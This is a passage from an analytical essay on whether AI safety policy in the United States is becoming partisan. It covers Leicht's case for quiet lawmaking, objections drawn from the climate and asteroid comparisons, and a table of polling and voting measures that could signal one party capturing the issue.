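- Work on local issues, where party matters less.
- Be honest in public, and keep facts separate from policy preferences.

The second has the best evidence, because 21 Republican senators voted for the Kigali Amendment long after climate had become partisan. The first is sound but insufficient. Presidents won over their own parties more reliably than other prominent allies did, so Hawley's support probably matters less than the next Republican nominee's would.

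Advice about flawed bills helps only if a better bill would have fared differently, which is doubtful for the 1993 energy tax. The data-centre moratorium Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in 2026 is a clearer example of poor design. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that it is so incoherent that even sympathisers defend it only as a way to send a message.

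Gage reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in 2026, across ten states. But people who vote against a data centre because of their electricity bill haven't expressed a view on whether AI could escape human control, and Heninger warned against letting one local partnership define a movement.

The essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* expands on the advice about unrelated goals with a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035, and who posts about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The essay therefore proposes that safety organisations take no position on other issues, that their public figures keep their other opinions private, and that the movement cultivate supporters on both the left and the right.

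Environmental history partly supports the idea that tying a risk to other causes can make it partisan, since environmentalists' older aims gave opponents a reason to call climate science a pretext. But asteroid searches got their funding by serving other goals, such as human spaceflight. A second cause seems to do harm when it belongs to one party, and can be useful when it doesn't. Keeping other causes out also can't remove a conflict of interests, and the essay acknowledges that carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries.

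One reader of the essay objected that the movement should have joined the left, which already distrusts AI companies. The author replied that many on the left think AI doesn't work, which is a different complaint, and that Republicans held power. Another reader expected AI to divide nationalists from internationalists, and a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg supports this. People with internationalist attitudes clearly preferred international rules, while those with nationalist attitudes had almost no such preference.

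The effective altruism movement has funded much AI safety work. *Politics is an EA blindspot*, a post written for that movement, suggests having openly partisan advocates in each party, as many corporations do. This fits Karol's account of parties better than strict neutrality does, because in that account what matters is whether a group has influence in both coalitions.

### Experts and joint endorsements

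The seven-country experiment on pandemic plans suggests that a proposal loses little support when it has joint or expert endorsement. Johnson's proposed summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies could produce a joint endorsement. The company heads would be the weakest endorsers because, although they know the technology, they aren't neutral, and Trump's allies already treat their warnings as self-interested. Independent scientists would be more credible, as long as neither party came to see them as opponents.

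### Legislating quietly

Leicht would keep some AI policy issues away from public attention. He separates issues that will become prominent anyway, such as jobs, from those that need precise rules, such as the safety of the most advanced models. On jobs, he advises preparing sensible proposals for politicians to adopt. On safety, he advises both industry and its critics to use their influence to keep the subject out of campaigns while negotiators work. He worries that once AI is prominent, policy will follow voters' mood about prices or corporations.

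Leicht's best example is the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Public anger defeated it because people with different complaints could all oppose it, but they had no shared idea of what to do next. In an earlier essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argued that critics could dismiss a movement built with donors' money as artificial, which would discredit the existing genuine concern.

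Leicht accepts that quiet lawmaking delays the public's say, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to try first and be judged on the result. That is a reasonable defence for a year or two. A bigger problem is that groups that are already organised have the advantage when an issue gets little public attention. Quiet lawmaking also left the asteroid survey without money, and low public attention didn't protect New START.

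It may also be too late to keep AI out of electoral politics. According to Gage, 56% of voters in a November 2026 exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters cited other concerns, including the cost of living, so AI was prominent but not decisive. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues, against Leicht, that a broader public base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

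### The case against avoiding division

An issue can become prominent without dividing the parties. The Y2K problem and the INF Treaty were both prominent and largely cross-partisan, which is evidence against the view that division over prominent issues is unavoidable because primaries and a two-party system reward politicians for taking sides. Prominence does make a split more likely when there is already something to fight over, as there is with AI.

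A second objection is that one committed party is worth more than two lukewarm ones. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that a partisan champion doesn't damage a popular issue. Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism because the policy was unpopular, and garrison expects similar pressure to work on AI. On this view, advocates should make the issue more prominent and fund groups on both sides.

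This is plausible for stopping something unpopular, as with the moratorium. The evidence is weaker for passing something new, since environmental spending was popular in both parties in 1990 and still lost Republican support. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act alone, but through a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote requirement and suits taxes and subsidies much better than safety rules. Until January 2029, they would also need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

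The third objection is that people overuse the climate comparison. Climate change divides the left and right far less in several other rich countries, so the split may have more to do with the United States than with global risks. The danger from AI could also arrive within years instead of decades, as the article in Resources stresses. That would give parties less time to harden their positions, but also less time to repair a split. The comparison is most useful as an example of early agreement that didn't last once someone proposed an expensive remedy.

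### Signs that capture has begun

Several measures could show whether one party is taking up concern about advanced AI while the other defines itself against it. The thresholds in the last column are judgements informed by the earlier cases.

| Measure | Latest figure | What would suggest capture |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Democrats minus share of Republicans voting for an AI safety bill | 99–1 Senate vote against the moratorium on state laws (2025) | Gaps above 50 points on two bills |
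| Members of Congress who have discussed losing control of AI | 18 Republicans, 21 Democrats (mid-2026) | One party's share falls below a quarter |
| Sponsors of state transparency bills | Four Democratic, four Republican, one joint | Nearly all new bills come from one party |
| Where each campaign network spends its money | Both networks have committees for each party | Over 80% of a network's money goes to one party |
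| Party that voters trust more on AI | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% (September 2026) | A double-digit lead as "neither" shrinks |
| Partisan gap on the risk of losing control | 5 points (June 2026) | Above 20 points, twice, in the same poll |

If AI follows the pattern of abortion, votes and bill sponsorship should divide by party before voters do. If it follows COVID-19, voters could divide first. Speeches may show a split earlier than either. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) applies software to about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, identifies those on AI and work, and classifies how each speaker defines the problem and what response they propose. Applying the same method to speeches in Congress about catastrophic risk would show whether the parties had begun to describe different dangers.

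Trust in the government's handling of AI depends heavily on who is in office, so a change of president will produce some false alarms about partisan division. Questions about the danger itself are more reliable, but the one in the table asked both whether losing control is a serious risk and whether Congress should make sure someone deals with it. If Republican agreement fell, pollsters who asked these separately could tell whether Republicans had turned against regulation or stopped believing in the risk. Climate change became much harder to negotiate over after Republicans stopped believing in the risk.
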